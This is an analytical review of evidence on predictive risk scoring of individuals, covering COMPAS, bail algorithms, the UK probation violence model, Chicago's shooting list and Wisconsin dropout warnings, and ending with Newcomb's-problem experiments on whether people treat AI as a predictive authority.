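Narayanan and Kapoor's book *AI Snake Oil* (2024) is about AI that can't do what its sellers advertise. The newsletter Creative Good quotes their conclusion that predictive AI "not only does not work today but will likely never work". Narayanan and Kapoor are much more optimistic about other uses of AI, such as knowledge work.

Much of their case comes from Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Against Predictive Optimization*. That is their name for using machine learning to predict someone's future and then making a decision about that person based on the prediction. The definition leaves out software that applies hand-written welfare rules, and policing tools that predict where crime will happen. The researchers went through 387 reports, articles and web pages, found 47 likely examples, and chose eight important ones that were still in use. Developers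 commonly claimed that their systems were accurate, fair and efficient. The researchers set seven flaws against these claims:

| Flaw | Example |
|---|---|
| A good prediction may not lead to a good decision | A student may be likely to drop out because he is moving to another city, so extra teaching won't keep him |
| The model predicts a stand-in for what matters | A tool for finding patients who need care predicts their healthcare costs, which are lower for people who struggle to get care |
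| The training data don't match the place of use | In some places that use one American bail tool, violent reoffending is less than a tenth as common as in the tool's training data, so courts detain too many people |
| Social outcomes are hard to predict | Some crimes are spur-of-the-moment acts |
| Errors fall unequally on different groups | If two groups have different base rates, a score that means the same risk in both can't also have the same false-alarm rate in both |
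| People can't challenge the decision | Dutch authorities using a fraud algorithm wrongly accused about 30,000 parents, who had no recourse |
| People change their behaviour to suit the score | A proposed score for allocating kidneys would have given patients less reason to protect their kidney function |

Wang and colleagues found concrete or partial evidence of all seven flaws in all eight systems, and they think developers should have to show that a system avoids these flaws before anyone uses it. The systems were hand-picked, so they can't show how common the flaws are, though the researchers argue that all seven are inherent in the method. Some of the flaws would remain even if forecasts were perfect. A college could know that a student will leave and still not know how to keep him. Buyers may therefore overestimate how useful a correct prediction is, as well as how often predictions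 are correct.

The researchers also say that many people misjudge how accurate these models are, partly because companies disclose so little. One paper on models from the hiring company HireVue reported AUCs of 0.68 to 0.81 and, without giving evidence, described anything above 0.60 as distinguishing between two classes "fairly well". At 0.60, a model comparing one person from each class ranks them the wrong way round four times in ten.

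Critics may spread the same belief. *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) summarises an argument by the technology scholar Lee Vinsel, who coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that relies on hype and adds to it. Someone who warns that an algorithm can control how people vote is repeating what its seller tells clients. For example, Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, became notorious for targeting voters by personality, but according to an account quoted in the paper, its product was barely better than chance at giving people the right personality scores.

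Raji and colleagues find a similar assumption in AI policy, where ethics guidelines rarely address the possibility that a system might not work as advertised. Audits of hiring tools mainly check whether the tools select enough people from protected groups, and seldom whether they pick people who do the job well. According to NEPC's *Start Where the Pain Is*, Vinsel has since complained that critics study the latest hyped technologies instead of the ones already causing harm.

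This is a plausible account of how a false belief could survive public debate, since a regulator who hears only that a system is dangerously powerful has little reason to ask whether it works. But showing that critics affect what institutions buy would require evidence about those institutions. A warning can also be right about a later technology even if it was wrong about the one that prompted it, and the evidence about voters and shoppers concerns advertising and recommendation systems from before ChatGPT.

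### Better than the judgment it replaces

"Does not work" can mean that a system falls short of its advertising or that it does worse than what it replaced. In *Predictive AI is Terrible (just not as terrible as humans)*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor's book, Inzlicht argues that only the comparison with what it replaced matters, and that predictive AI usually does better. This argument goes back to the psychologist Paul Meehl, a co-author of the 1968 paper on civil commitment. In the 1950s he reviewed studies that compared statistical formulas with clinicians' judgments and found that the clinicians almost never did better.

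A poor model can still be worth using. Suppose 100 of 1,000 families are heading for a crisis and an agency can afford to help 100. Choosing at random would reach about 10 of the families heading for a crisis. If caseworkers would reach 15 and a model would reach 25, the model would be wrong about three quarters of the families it picks, but it would reach 10 more of those in need than the caseworkers would on the same budget.

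The economists Jon Kleinberg, Jens Ludwig, Sendhil Mullainathan and a co-author argued that many policy decisions need only a forecast. Their example was deciding whether to take an umbrella. Taking one doesn't affect the weather, so you only need to know whether it will rain. Wang and colleagues replied that they have never come across a real policy problem like this. A judge who sets higher bail may make the defendant more likely to reoffend, and the people at highest risk may not be those who would benefit most from help. In the example of the 1,000 families, the model's advantage could disappear if the extra families it found were the hardest to help.

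The strongest recent defence is by Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Algorithms*. They estimated the return on algorithms for four decisions: whom to release before trial, which workplaces to inspect, which emergency patients to test for a heart attack, and which college students to put in remedial classes. Their measure divides the benefit to the people affected by the net cost to the government:

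return = benefit to people ÷ (government's spending − government's savings)

In the college case, a randomised trial compared an algorithm with the usual placement test. The algorithm raised the share of students placed in college-level English by 13.6 percentage points, and pass rates did not fall. Per student, it cost $140 to run, saved the government $230 and saved the student $150. The return is the student's savings divided by the government's net cost, or 150 ÷ (140 − 230). When a policy saves the government more than it costs, as this one did, economists set the ratio to infinity, however small the benefits. All four algorithms had infinite returns, as did about 15 percent of the 130 policies in a library of such estimates.

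Ludwig and colleagues give two reasons for the high returns. Officials often rank cases badly, which leaves a lot of room for improvement, and software can repeat a ranking many times at little extra cost.

These results are weaker evidence about predicting people than they first appear. The inspection algorithm predicts injuries at workplaces, not what any person will do, and the heart-attack algorithm detects something that is already happening. The college algorithm replaced a test score, so it shows the value of using more information, not that machines judge better than people. The other three estimates are calculated from past data and depend on assumptions about what officials or doctors would do. Ludwig and colleagues acknowledge such limits and call for more research, not immediate expansion. They also cite a study of police misconduct in which an algorithm was only modestly better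 than counting an officer's past incidents. So the case for complex models is much weaker where a simple rule is available than where the alternative is unaided judgment.

### Prediction as a source of power

Shoshana Zuboff, an emerita professor at Harvard Business School, also thinks that prediction works, and she sees that as the danger. In *Surveillance Capitalism and the Challenge of Collective Action*, Zuboff (2019) argues that Google became rich by predicting people's behaviour and selling the predictions to advertisers. In her account, competition then pushed companies to gather more data to improve their predictions, then to gather more varied and intimate data from people's homes, cars, voices and moods, and finally to shape people's behaviour, which they found was the surest way to predict it.

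Zuboff's evidence includes Google's revenue, which rose from $86 million in 2001 to $3.2 billion in 2004. This shows that advertisers valued the predictions, but advertisers don't need to be right about individuals. If targeting raises the share of people who click on an ad from 1 in 100 to 2 in 100, the ad space is worth about twice as much, even though 98 people still ignore the ad. A data scientist at a drugstore chain, whom Zuboff quotes, similarly counts changing the behaviour of 5 percent of customers as a success. This real power over a population is compatible with the low scores for predicting individuals in studies of life outcomes.

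Zuboff also says Cambridge Analytica used the industry's standard methods to manipulate people. Vinsel's objection applies to this claim if the firm's personality scores were barely better than chance. But the last stage of her argument doesn't depend on accurate forecasts. A company that can shut down a car's engine when a payment is late has power over the driver even if it can't predict who will pay late. This kind of control may also make a company's forecasts more accurate without the company understanding anyone better.

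### Useful whether or not it works

Narayanan offers another explanation in an interview with Hendrix (2024) about the book *AI Snake Oil*. He says that "broken AI is appealing to broken institutions". Companies receive hundreds or thousands of applications for a job and can't read them all properly. He thinks many AI hiring tools are little more than elaborate random number generators, but they still cut the pile to ten candidates and give the hiring department an excuse for the choice.

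Even a useless hiring tool gives a company a justification for its decisions. A lottery would cut the pile of applications just as quickly and cost almost nothing, but the company would find it hard to tell a rejected applicant, or a court, that it had chosen at random. Public agencies can benefit from predictive tools in the same way. Wang and colleagues write that predictive optimization seems to take the politics out of policymaking, because officials can present a rule as a pattern in the data rather than their own choice.

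A score can be useful in other ways too. It can give an officer a reason to stop someone, as may happen when the US Border Patrol flags drivers for their travel patterns. It can reduce the need for staff. The maker of Velogica, a life-insurance tool, advertises that people assess fewer than 5 percent of applications. It can also give an organisation a use for records it already holds, which makes prediction cheap to try. The New Republic's *AI Scams Are the Point* criticises Narayanan and Kapoor for focusing on which AI works when it also matters who controls it and for what purpose.

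A predictive system can save on staff even if nobody believes its scores, but it can protect a manager from blame only if people such as applicants, judges or journalists take the scores seriously. The manager can privately think the scores are worthless. So exaggerated belief in AI could help these systems spread even if no buyer shares it.

### How to tell the explanations apart

Each explanation implies different behaviour by the organisations that buy these systems. The hit rate in the last row is a system's precision in actual use.

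| | Belief | Performance | Institutional interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does adoption follow measured accuracy? | No, it follows vendors' claims and AI's reputation | Yes, it follows measured improvement on current practice | No, it follows caseloads, budgets and the need to justify decisions |
| Do buyers test systems before use? | Seldom, because they think they know the answer | Yes, against current practice and simple rules | Only as far as the law or critics force them to |
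| Do they drop systems after bad results? | Yes, once they learn of the results | Yes, if something else does better | No, unless the results embarrass them |
| Do they publish hit rates? | They have no reason to hide them, but may never have calculated them | They track them and have good reason to publish them | They prefer to report cases processed or money saved |

Individual cases rarely fit only one explanation. The health-software company Epic released a tool in 2017 to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and claimed an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. Hundreds of American hospitals used it before a 2021 study found an AUC of 0.63, and Epic later stopped selling the one-size-fits-all version. This looks like evidence correcting a mistaken belief, but there had also been a series of news reports, and a company that cared only about its reputation might have done the same.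 Bad publicity can end the use of a system without new evidence about its accuracy. According to Wang and colleagues, Oregon withdrew a tool for choosing which families to investigate after critics described racial bias in a similar tool elsewhere.

The credit-scoring company FICO is a better example of performance guiding a choice. It found that complex machine learning was only slightly more accurate than simpler regression, and kept the simpler models because they were easier to interpret. By contrast, Raji and colleagues report that New York's transit authority went ahead with facial recognition after a pilot had a reported error rate of 100 percent. Facial recognition identifies people rather than forecasting what they will do, but the case shows that a programme can continue after its pilot fails completely. The authority may have wanted the system for other reasons or expected it to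 improve.

Missing tests and unpublished results are also ambiguous. New York City's courts began using a new algorithm for pretrial release in 2019. By early 2024 every courtroom in the city was using it, but its formal evaluation was still unfinished. Yet Ludwig, whose research centre helped to build it, cares whether algorithms work. Companies may also hide accurate predictions. In Zuboff's account, Google kept its methods secret partly because they gave it an advantage over competitors.

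All three explanations can be true of the same system. A police chief may believe a vendor's claims while the finance department wants to save on staff and the lawyers want a documented reason for each stop. An agency may also buy a system because it believes in it, then keep it to avoid admitting a mistake.

Records from before a purchase would help to separate the three explanations, especially if they showed whether anyone had asked what the system's precision would be at the local base rate. Researchers could also offer buyers a simple rule that was cheaper than the complex model and just as accurate. Buyers who cared only about performance should take it, while those who believed in AI or wanted its prestige to deflect criticism might not. The most informative test would be to give some buyers bad results privately, before any journalist had them. An agency that had sincerely overestimated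 its system should then drop it or change how it used it, but one that wanted the score to deflect criticism would have no reason to do either.

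## How risk scores for individuals have performed

Courts, police forces and schools have used risk scores for long enough that there is evidence of how the scores performed. A *risk score* is a number that expresses how likely someone is to do something or have something happen to them. Scores can do harm because they are inaccurate, because of what officials do to people with high scores, or because the records used to calculate them are biased. A better model fixes only inaccuracy, so it matters which of these caused the harm in each case.

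### COMPAS and people with no training

COMPAS, owned by the company Equivant, is one of the most widely used risk tools in American criminal justice. *Understanding risk with FOTRES?* describes how Equivant turns defendants' answers to 137 questions into scores from 1 to 10. The questions include whether their parents ever went to jail and how many of their friends take illegal drugs.

Dressel and Farid (2018), in *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*, compared COMPAS with 400 people recruited online. Each participant read 50 short descriptions of real defendants from Broward County, Florida, and said whether each would commit another crime within two years. The descriptions gave only the defendant's sex, age, current charge and numbers of adult and juvenile offences. Participants were right 62 percent of the time, and COMPAS 65 percent. A simple formula using only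 the defendant's age and number of previous convictions did about as well as COMPAS.

Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020) suspected in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* that the experiment had made the task unusually easy for people. Participants saw a few relevant facts and learned after every guess whether they were right, whereas a judge reads a long, disorganized file and may never find out whether the defendant reoffended. The researchers repeated the experiment with 645 new participants, some of whom received no feedback, and added other sets of cases. The table shows the share of correct predictions for the Broward County defendants.

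| Who or what made the prediction | Any rearrest (base rate 48%) | Rearrest for violence (base rate 11%) |
|---|---|---|
| A rule that nobody will reoffend | 52% | 89% |
| Participants without feedback | 62% | 60% |
| Participants with feedback | 64% | 83% |
| COMPAS | 65% | 89% |
| The researchers' own regression | 68% | 89% |

The original result was replicated for rearrest of any kind. COMPAS predicted violence much more accurately than the participants did, but only because the participants kept overestimating the risk, even though the researchers had repeatedly told them the base rate. Its predictions of violence were no more accurate than assuming that nobody would reoffend.

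Ranking people by risk is a fairer test when the event is rare. Lin and colleagues also used records of 1,954 people in a southwestern state, 9 percent of whom went back to prison. When participants had 15 facts about each person and no feedback, the half they considered riskiest included 58 percent of those who went back, slightly more than the 50 percent expected from picking at random. The riskier half included 74 percent of them when ranked by a checklist called the LSI-R, and 80 percent when ranked by the researchers' regression. Both did clearly better than the participants, but because so few people went back to prison, about 87 percent of those in the LSI-R's riskier half did not.

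These experiments did not involve judges, so they can't show whether COMPAS changed anyone's sentence. The best-known complaint about it is that its errors affected Black and white defendants differently. *Algorithmic fairness* recounts that the news organisation ProPublica examined the scores of more than 10,000 people arrested in Broward County and found that, among defendants who did not reoffend within two years, COMPAS had wrongly rated Black defendants as higher risk nearly twice as often as white ones. The company behind COMPAS replied, according to Massive Science, that the tool was working as intended, because Black defendants had a higher base rate of reoffending.

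The company is right about the arithmetic, since unequal base rates lead to unequal false alarms. But the data measure reoffending by rearrest. If police arrest Black people more readily than others for the same conduct, the measured base rate overstates how often Black people reoffend, and any score that accurately predicts rearrest overstates their risk too. Researchers can't detect that bias by checking the score against more arrests.

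### Comparing an algorithm with judges

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) compared an algorithm with the judges who decide which defendants in New York City go home before trial. State law allowed those judges to consider only whether a defendant would return to court. The comparison is difficult because nobody knows whether a jailed defendant would have returned. Jailed and released defendants with similar files may also differ, because judges may have jailed people for good reasons that the file doesn't record, such as how they behaved in the courtroom.

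The researchers got around this by using differences in leniency between judges. Cases reach judges more or less at random, so lenient and strict judges see similar defendants. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants and a strict judge releases 80 of another 100.

1. Start with the 90 people the lenient judge released. The researchers know whether each of them came back to court.
2. Let the algorithm jail the 10 it ranks as riskiest, which leaves 80.
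3. Count how many of those 80 missed court, and compare this with the strict judge's 80.

The algorithm and the strict judge have now each released 80 people out of 100, and no outcomes are missing. If fewer of the algorithm's 80 missed court, its choices were better than the strict judge's, as they were in the study.

The study is better known for larger estimates from a simulation. If the algorithm had made every decision, it could have cut missed court dates by up to 24.7 percent without jailing more people, or jailed up to 41.9 percent fewer people without more missed dates. These figures are less certain because the algorithm would have released some people whom the judges jailed. The researchers had to estimate how those people would have behaved, based on released defendants with similar records, and then check how wrong that estimate could be before the algorithm's advantage disappeared.

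Mullainathan, who co-wrote the study, cites it as evidence that judges release many high-risk people while jailing low-risk ones. He adds that judges vary widely in how they treat the same type of defendant, and that the same judge's decisions vary from day to day. Such findings support Inzlicht's view that a score only has to do better than the human judgment it replaces.

This is the right comparison for bail, because a judge must decide about every defendant with or without a score. But Kleinberg and colleagues tested a machine-learning model making decisions by itself, so their result doesn't show how well the simple checklists in most courtrooms work, or what happens when a judge can overrule the score.

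### Recent checks on pretrial and probation scores

One such checklist, the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), gives judges separate scores for the risk of missing court, of any new arrest and of a new violent arrest. The philanthropic organisation Arnold Ventures developed it from about 750,000 cases in 300 jurisdictions, according to the *Statewide Validation of the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) in New Mexico*.

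Advancing Pretrial's *PSA Research*, from the project that supports the tool, reports an AUC of 0.61 for new arrests and 0.66 for new violent arrests, where guessing scores 0.5. Of the people released, 8.3 percent had a new violent arrest, but fewer than 2 percent of people received one of the two highest scores for violence. Even if police had arrested all these high scorers for a violent crime, they would have made up only about a quarter of the people arrested for one.

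In *A Revalidation Study of Bernalillo County's Public Safety Assessment*, Severson and Ferguson found similar accuracy in 22,387 felony cases from New Mexico between 2017 and 2023. The AUCs ranged from 0.58 to 0.69, which they describe as "fair" to "good". The assessment's warning flag for violence performed poorly for Black defendants.

These AUCs compare the PSA's ranking of people with chance, not with a judge's ranking or a rule based on age and previous convictions. They also don't show whether judges made better decisions after seeing the scores. And because they cover only released defendants, they lack outcomes for people who were detained, the same gap that Kleinberg and colleagues had to work around.

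In April 2025 *The Guardian* reported that the UK was creating a tool to identify the people most likely to kill. The Ministry of Justice answered that this was a research project and that no one was using it to make decisions. *Risk of Serious Violence of those already known to the Probation Service* (Setchi, Madgwick and colleagues, 2025) describes the ministry's research, which compared complex models with a simple one.

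The researchers studied 274,811 people in England and Wales who had a conviction and a completed risk assessment by the start of 2015. They used more than 1,500 variables from prison, probation and police records up to that date to try to predict who would be convicted of serious non-sexual violence in the next nine years. The category covers killings and attacks that caused serious harm. In that time, 4.5 percent of the men and 1.9 percent of the women were convicted of such an offence.

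They scored their models by averaging precision over all possible cut-offs. On this measure, a model that guesses at random scores the same as the base rate, which was 0.045 for men. The results for men were:

- 0.137 for logistic regression, the standard simple method;
- 0.139 for an "explainable boosting machine", the model the researchers preferred;
- 0.140 for XGBoost, a decision-tree model.

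All three did better than the ministry's existing tool and about three times as well as guessing, but the simplest and the most complex differed in performance by only 0.003.

At the ministry's current cut-off, about 1 in 5 of the men the preferred model flagged went on to commit serious violence. Setchi and colleagues report a figure of roughly 1 in 15 for women, but it was only about 1 in 22 among women whose data had not been used to build the model. This last figure is very uncertain because there were few such women.

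The researchers don't report recall, the share of men later convicted of serious violence whom the model had flagged, but it can be estimated from their other figures. In the data used to build the model, 20 percent of the men it flagged were later convicted, and it classified 93.3 percent of all men correctly. Out of every 1,000 men, 45 were later convicted. These figures imply that the model flagged about 37 men per 1,000, including about 7 of those 45, and missed the other 38. Flagging nobody would have been correct for 95.5 percent of men, slightly more than the model's 93.3 percent.

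Two large police forces supplied records of dropped charges and of incidents that never led to a charge, but these did not significantly improve the ministry's predictions either. This is weak evidence that such records don't help, because they covered less than a tenth of the people in the study. Records of behaviour in prison were more useful. Men under 25 who had assaulted prison staff were four times as likely as the average person in the study to commit serious violence later.

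Setchi and colleagues say that nobody can predict such an offence with high certainty, because it depends on situations a person may never encounter. They add that probation staff already supervise the riskiest people more closely. If that supervision prevents offences, some of the people it stopped will look like false alarms. The study changed nothing for the people in it, though the researchers recommend adding prison behaviour to future tools.

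### Chicago's list

A judge has to make a decision about every defendant, and a probation service has to decide how closely to supervise each person assigned to it. But nobody had to draw up a list of Chicagoans likely to be involved in a shooting, so the list has to be better than having no list, not just better than a police officer's guesses.

Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood evaluated the pilot for RAND, a research organisation, in *Predictions put into practice* (2016). The first model used only two facts about each person: how many of their associates (people arrested alongside them) had later become homicide victims, and how many of their associates' associates had. In March 2013 the police gave local commanders a list of 426 people, chosen from the model's ranking after officers had reviewed it.

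Commanders received almost no guidance on what to do with the names. The researchers watched 48 presentations at the meetings where commanders accounted for their districts' performance, and in more than two thirds of them nobody mentioned the list. Most districts simply told officers to make contact with the people on it.

To measure the effect, Saunders and colleagues compared people on the list with similar people who were not. Many people with comparable risk scores were left off because each district had its own quota and officers had some discretion. The researchers weighted this group to match the listed people on age, arrests, earlier contact with the police and links to homicide victims, and followed both groups for a year.

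The people on the list were no less likely than the others to become victims of a shooting or a homicide. Three of them, or 0.7 percent, died by homicide. That is more than 200 times the rate among residents without an arrest record, but only about twice the rate among 17,754 other people with links to a homicide victim. The city had 405 homicides that year, so 402 of the victims were not on the list.

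The city had about four fewer homicides a month after the pilot began. When Saunders and colleagues reran the analysis as if the list had started one to six months earlier, they found a similar fall each time. The decline had begun before the list was introduced, so they did not attribute it to the list.

Police were more likely to arrest listed people for shootings, which was the only clear change in outcomes. The odds were 2.88 times as high as for the comparison group, but this estimate is based on only nine arrests among listed people, and its standard error implies a range of about 1.2 to 6.7. Police told the researchers that officers had looked through the list for suspects after a shooting. The study can't show whether this helped officers solve more cases or led them to arrest people because they were on the list.

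By July 2018, the programme had grown far beyond the pilot and had scored 399,412 people, according to the Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020). The police scored everyone they had arrested in the four years before the calculation, including people arrested only for non-violent misdemeanours. They did not score people who had been shot but never arrested. The police did not update the scores between August 2016 and January 2019. One district commander believed that about 95 percent of the people with scores were gang members or associates, but police records confirmed only 16 percent as members.

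Chicago's risk scores were meant to identify people who needed help, but every sworn officer could see them, including those looking for people to arrest. From 2015, officers wrote the scores into arrest reports. Commanders could use them to help select people for tougher prosecution, and KSL's *Chicago police end effort to predict gun offenders, victims* reports that police also used them to pick people for targeted busts. An arrest raised a person's score even if a court later acquitted them. Someone who received an official warning visit because of a high score could face harsher charges if arrested again.

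The Chicago Office of Inspector General also found that nobody had evaluated versions two to five of the model. By the time RAND published its results on the first version, the police said they were using the fifth. The model's developers told RAND that 29 percent of the 400 people with the highest scores in a later version were involved in gun violence within 18 months. That would be a large improvement, but better predictions alone would not have stopped police from using the scores to build prosecutions.

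The police ended the programme on 1 November 2019, a month after its $3.8 million in federal grants ran out. They had no plan to continue without the grants and had never obtained the model from the institute that built it, so the closure is weak evidence that they had lost faith in the predictions.

Because its predictions weren't very accurate, such a short list couldn't have prevented many killings. The harm to people on it came mostly from what police and prosecutors could do with a score, and from counting arrests as if they were crimes. Heller and colleagues, who built the later, more accurate Chicago model, argue that police shouldn't use such predictions to target people, and that social services should use them to offer help.

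### Dropout warnings in Wisconsin

From 2012 to 2023, the Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction gave schools a risk score for every middle-school student, using more than 40 facts about each one. The scores were meant to help students, but *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) notes that the department never told schools how to act on them and did not systematically record what the schools did.

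*Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo et al., 2023) used nearly a decade of data to evaluate the state's dropout early warning system. The system accurately ranked students by their risk of dropping out. It may have raised graduation rates by a few percent, but the researchers couldn't rule out that it had no effect.

The researchers also compared targeting students by individual risk score with a much cruder method that used only facts about students' surroundings, such as their school and district. They concluded that the cruder method could direct help just as efficiently.

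A risk score can be accurate and still add nothing to what is known from school dropout rates. Suppose 40 of 100 students at one school drop out, and 5 of 100 at another. A model that gives every student at a school the same score, based only on which school it is, has an AUC of 0.75 if ties count as half. That is far better than the PSA's 0.61 for new arrests, but the model can't tell students at the same school apart. If the state can help only 100 students, it can help everyone at the first school and reach 40 of the 45 future dropouts without scoring anyone.

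The differences between real schools are less clear-cut, and a score would be more useful if a school could help only a few of its students. Still, Wisconsin's main problem was the lack of a plan for using its individual forecasts, not inaccurate scores or, as in Chicago, harsh treatment of the people who had them. A list of struggling schools might have been enough.

### Forecasting places instead of people

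Police also use software to forecast where crime will happen. *What Works in American Policing Part 6*, a July 2026 review from the R Street Institute, an American think tank, is more favourable to these location forecasts than to most predictive policing. It treats the best of them as an extension of "hot spots" policing, which sends patrols to the few locations where crime concentrates and has some of the strongest evidence in criminology. The review says results in other applications are more mixed and that police should confirm a tool works before relying on it.

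Two tests of the same company's methods seem to contradict each other. One, reported in Mohler (2015), was a field trial in which forecasting software predicted 1.4 to 2.2 times as much crime as a crime analyst did. Patrols that followed the software reduced crime by an average of 7.4 percent, while patrols that followed the analyst had no significant effect. Developers of the software, then sold as PredPol, co-wrote the study.

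In 2023 the news organisation The Markup tested the product, by then called Geolitica, by comparing 23,631 of its forecasts for Plainfield, New Jersey, with the crimes people later reported. Fewer than 100 forecasts, or under half a percent, matched a reported crime of the predicted type. A police captain there said officers had rarely used the forecasts, if at all, so they probably did little good or harm.

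Both results could be correct, because The Markup didn't compare the software with an analyst. Each forecast covers a small area for a single shift, and on most shifts no crime happens there. If an analyst's choices matched a crime 0.2 percent of the time and the software's 0.4 percent, the software would be right twice as often and still wrong 249 times out of 250. A mistaken forecast about a place wastes some of a patrol's time, but a mistaken forecast about a person can later appear in an arrest report. Place forecasts can still harm people if officers stop more residents in the highlighted areas. Reported crime also reflects where police and victims make reports, as well as where crimes occur.

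### Finding people fixated on violence

Killings by people who are fixated on violence but have no clear ideology are among the rarest acts that officials hope to predict. *Current evidence around the cause of violence-fixated individuals* (UK Government Office for Science, September 2026) summarises a March 2025 meeting of academic, industry and government experts on such people. The experts considered each case "unique and complex", with the same risk factors, such as early trauma, family breakdown, grievances and online activity, mattering in different ways and combinations from one person to the next. They thought this made it harder for systems such as Prevent, the government's counter-extremism programme, to identify cases.

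According to the notes, an FBI study found that 25 percent of active shooters had been diagnosed with a mental illness, but a diagnosis shouldn't be treated as a predictor because mental illness is so common. If 20 percent of the population had a diagnosis, for example, having one would multiply a person's already tiny odds of becoming a shooter by only about 1.3. Several risk factors together would raise the odds further, but they also occur together in many people who never hurt anyone.

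Some warning signs also appear late. The experts observed that losing a protective influence, such as a loving relationship, often speeds up a person's move towards violence. A score calculated from last year's records would not reflect a more recent loss.

The notes summarize expert opinion and contain no test of how many attackers anyone could have identified in advance. The experts thought that agencies could identify more of these people by sharing data and working together, if they had enough funding. This could be consistent with the Ministry of Justice's finding that extra police data added nothing significant, because the ministry was scoring people who already had convictions, while a teacher, a doctor and a police officer might each know one worrying fact about someone with no criminal record. The experts also found little evidence about which interventions work, and most of it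 concerned late stages, so agencies that identified the right person early would have little research on what to do next.

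## Whether people believe AI knows what they will do

A risk score usually affects people through the officials who act on it, but a prediction can also affect people directly if they believe its source already knows what they will do. Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, call such a source a *predictive authority*. They ran four preregistered online studies with 1,305 participants, adapting an old puzzle about prediction to test whether people treat AI this way.

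### Newcomb's problem

According to *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?* (2010), William Newcomb stated the puzzle in 1960 but never published it. The philosopher Robert Nozick first discussed it in print in 1969.

A person faces two boxes. A transparent one holds $1,000, and an opaque one holds either $1 million or nothing. The person may take both boxes or only the opaque one. A predictor has already examined the person and guessed what they would do. It put $1 million in the opaque box if it predicted they would take only that box, and left it empty if it predicted they would take both. The person knows all this and knows the predictor is usually right, but nothing they do now can change what is in the box.

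One argument for taking both boxes is that doing so yields $1,000 more whether or not the million is there ($1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000, or $1,000 instead of nothing). This reasoning is *causal* because it considers only what the choice can bring about.

The opposing argument is that people who take only the opaque box usually find a million dollars in it, and people who take both usually don't. This is *evidential* reasoning, because it treats a person's choice as evidence of what the predictor has already done. If the predictor is right with probability p, the average winnings are:

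- p × $1,000,000 for people who take one box
- $1,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000,000 for people who take both

The first amount is larger whenever p is above 0.5005, so even a predictor barely better than a coin toss would be good enough.

People divide almost evenly between taking one box and taking both, and many on each side think the other side is being silly. Newcomb would have taken one box, asking "why fight a God-like being?" Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, argues for taking both if the predictor is only fairly accurate and works by realistic means, such as statistical patterns. Neal thinks near-perfect prediction would require simulating the person's thoughts, in which case the person couldn't tell whether they were the real chooser or the simulation, and should take one box.

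### Giving up a sure dollar

Naito and Shirado used smaller sums. Box A always held $1. Box B held $3 if an "AI system" had predicted that the participant would take only Box B, and was empty otherwise.

| | Box B holds $3 | Box B is empty |
|---|---|---|
| Participant takes both boxes | $4 | $1 |
| Participant takes only Box B | $3 | $0 |

Participants had to pass a comprehension check. The researchers told them that the contents of Box B could no longer change, but not how accurate the AI was. The program made no real predictions. In Study 1, for instance, it "predicted" that everyone would take only Box B. The researchers told comparison groups that a random device had decided what went into the box.

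| Share taking only Box B | AI | Random device |
|---|---|---|
| Study 1 (200 people) | 41% | 26% |
| Study 2, no interaction beforehand | 45.0% | 15.3% |
| Study 2, after interacting with the system | 42.0% | 15.3% |

In Study 2, some of the 601 participants first answered eight questions from a chatbot running on GPT-4.1. The researchers had instructed it to make people feel "understood" and "predicted", and to finish by saying that it knew what they would do next. The effect of this conversation did not differ significantly from that of simply calling the system an AI.

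Across both studies, about 43 percent of people gave up the sure dollar with the AI, 2.4 times the 18 percent who did so with the random device. In terms of odds, the AI raised the odds of giving it up from about 0.22 to 0.75, a factor of 3.39 (95 percent confidence interval 2.45 to 4.70).

Naito and Shirado write that over 40 percent of participants treated AI as a predictive authority. That figure is too high, because 18 percent gave up the dollar even when nobody had claimed to predict anything. The difference, about 25 percentage points, is a better estimate of the share of participants swayed by the AI label.

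How much people lose by taking only Box B depends on what the AI predicts. If it always predicts that they will take only Box B, those who do so get $3 instead of the $4 they would get by taking both boxes. When 42.9 percent of people take only Box B, average earnings fall by 0.429 ÷ 4, or 10.7 percent. If the AI always predicts both boxes, the same people get nothing instead of $1, and average earnings fall by 42.9 percent.

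Study 3 presented the puzzle as everyday situations, with no money at stake. In one story, a company has interviewed you and made its final hiring decision. It made you an offer only if it predicted that you wouldn't interview elsewhere. Before you learn the result, an equally attractive company invites you to an interview. Declining is like taking one box, because you give up something useful without changing the first company's decision. The other stories involved a coupon for mobile data and paid tasks on a freelancing site.

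The 303 participants gave up the benefit in 10.6 percent of cases when the story contained no prediction, 26.7 percent when an AI had made one, and 36.6 percent when a human expert had. So the effect was not specific to AI. Part of the difference may come from people who disliked the idea of an AI judging them, since some wrote that they wouldn't want to work for a company that hired this way.

Other comments suggest that some people didn't accept that the decision was final. One participant declined the second interview so as not to "jeopardize" the first company's offer. Another wrote that the AI "will screen me out" for applying to two tasks. If a decision is still open, it makes sense to behave as the company wants, even for someone who considers only what their choice can cause. The same doubt could have affected the studies with real money, because online participants can't check when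 someone filled a box. Some of those who gave up the dollar may have distrusted the researchers rather than trusted the AI.

### How accurate participants thought the AI was

In Study 2, after choosing but before seeing the result, participants also estimated how many times out of 100 the AI would match their choice. The average estimate was about 62 for the AI and 50 for the random device. People therefore credited the AI with some ability to predict them, though they had seen no evidence of it and the researchers had not built any into the system.

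That belief is too weak to justify giving up the dollar. With these payoffs, evidential reasoning favours taking only Box B if

3p > 1 + 3(1 − p)

The left side is the average payoff from taking only Box B, and the right side is the average payoff from taking both boxes. Rearranging gives 6p > 4, so p must be more than two thirds. At 62 percent, taking only Box B pays an average of 3 × 0.62 = $1.86, and taking both pays an average of 1 + 3 × 0.38 = $2.14. Under causal reasoning, taking both boxes is better at any level of accuracy, so a typical participant should have taken both on either theory.

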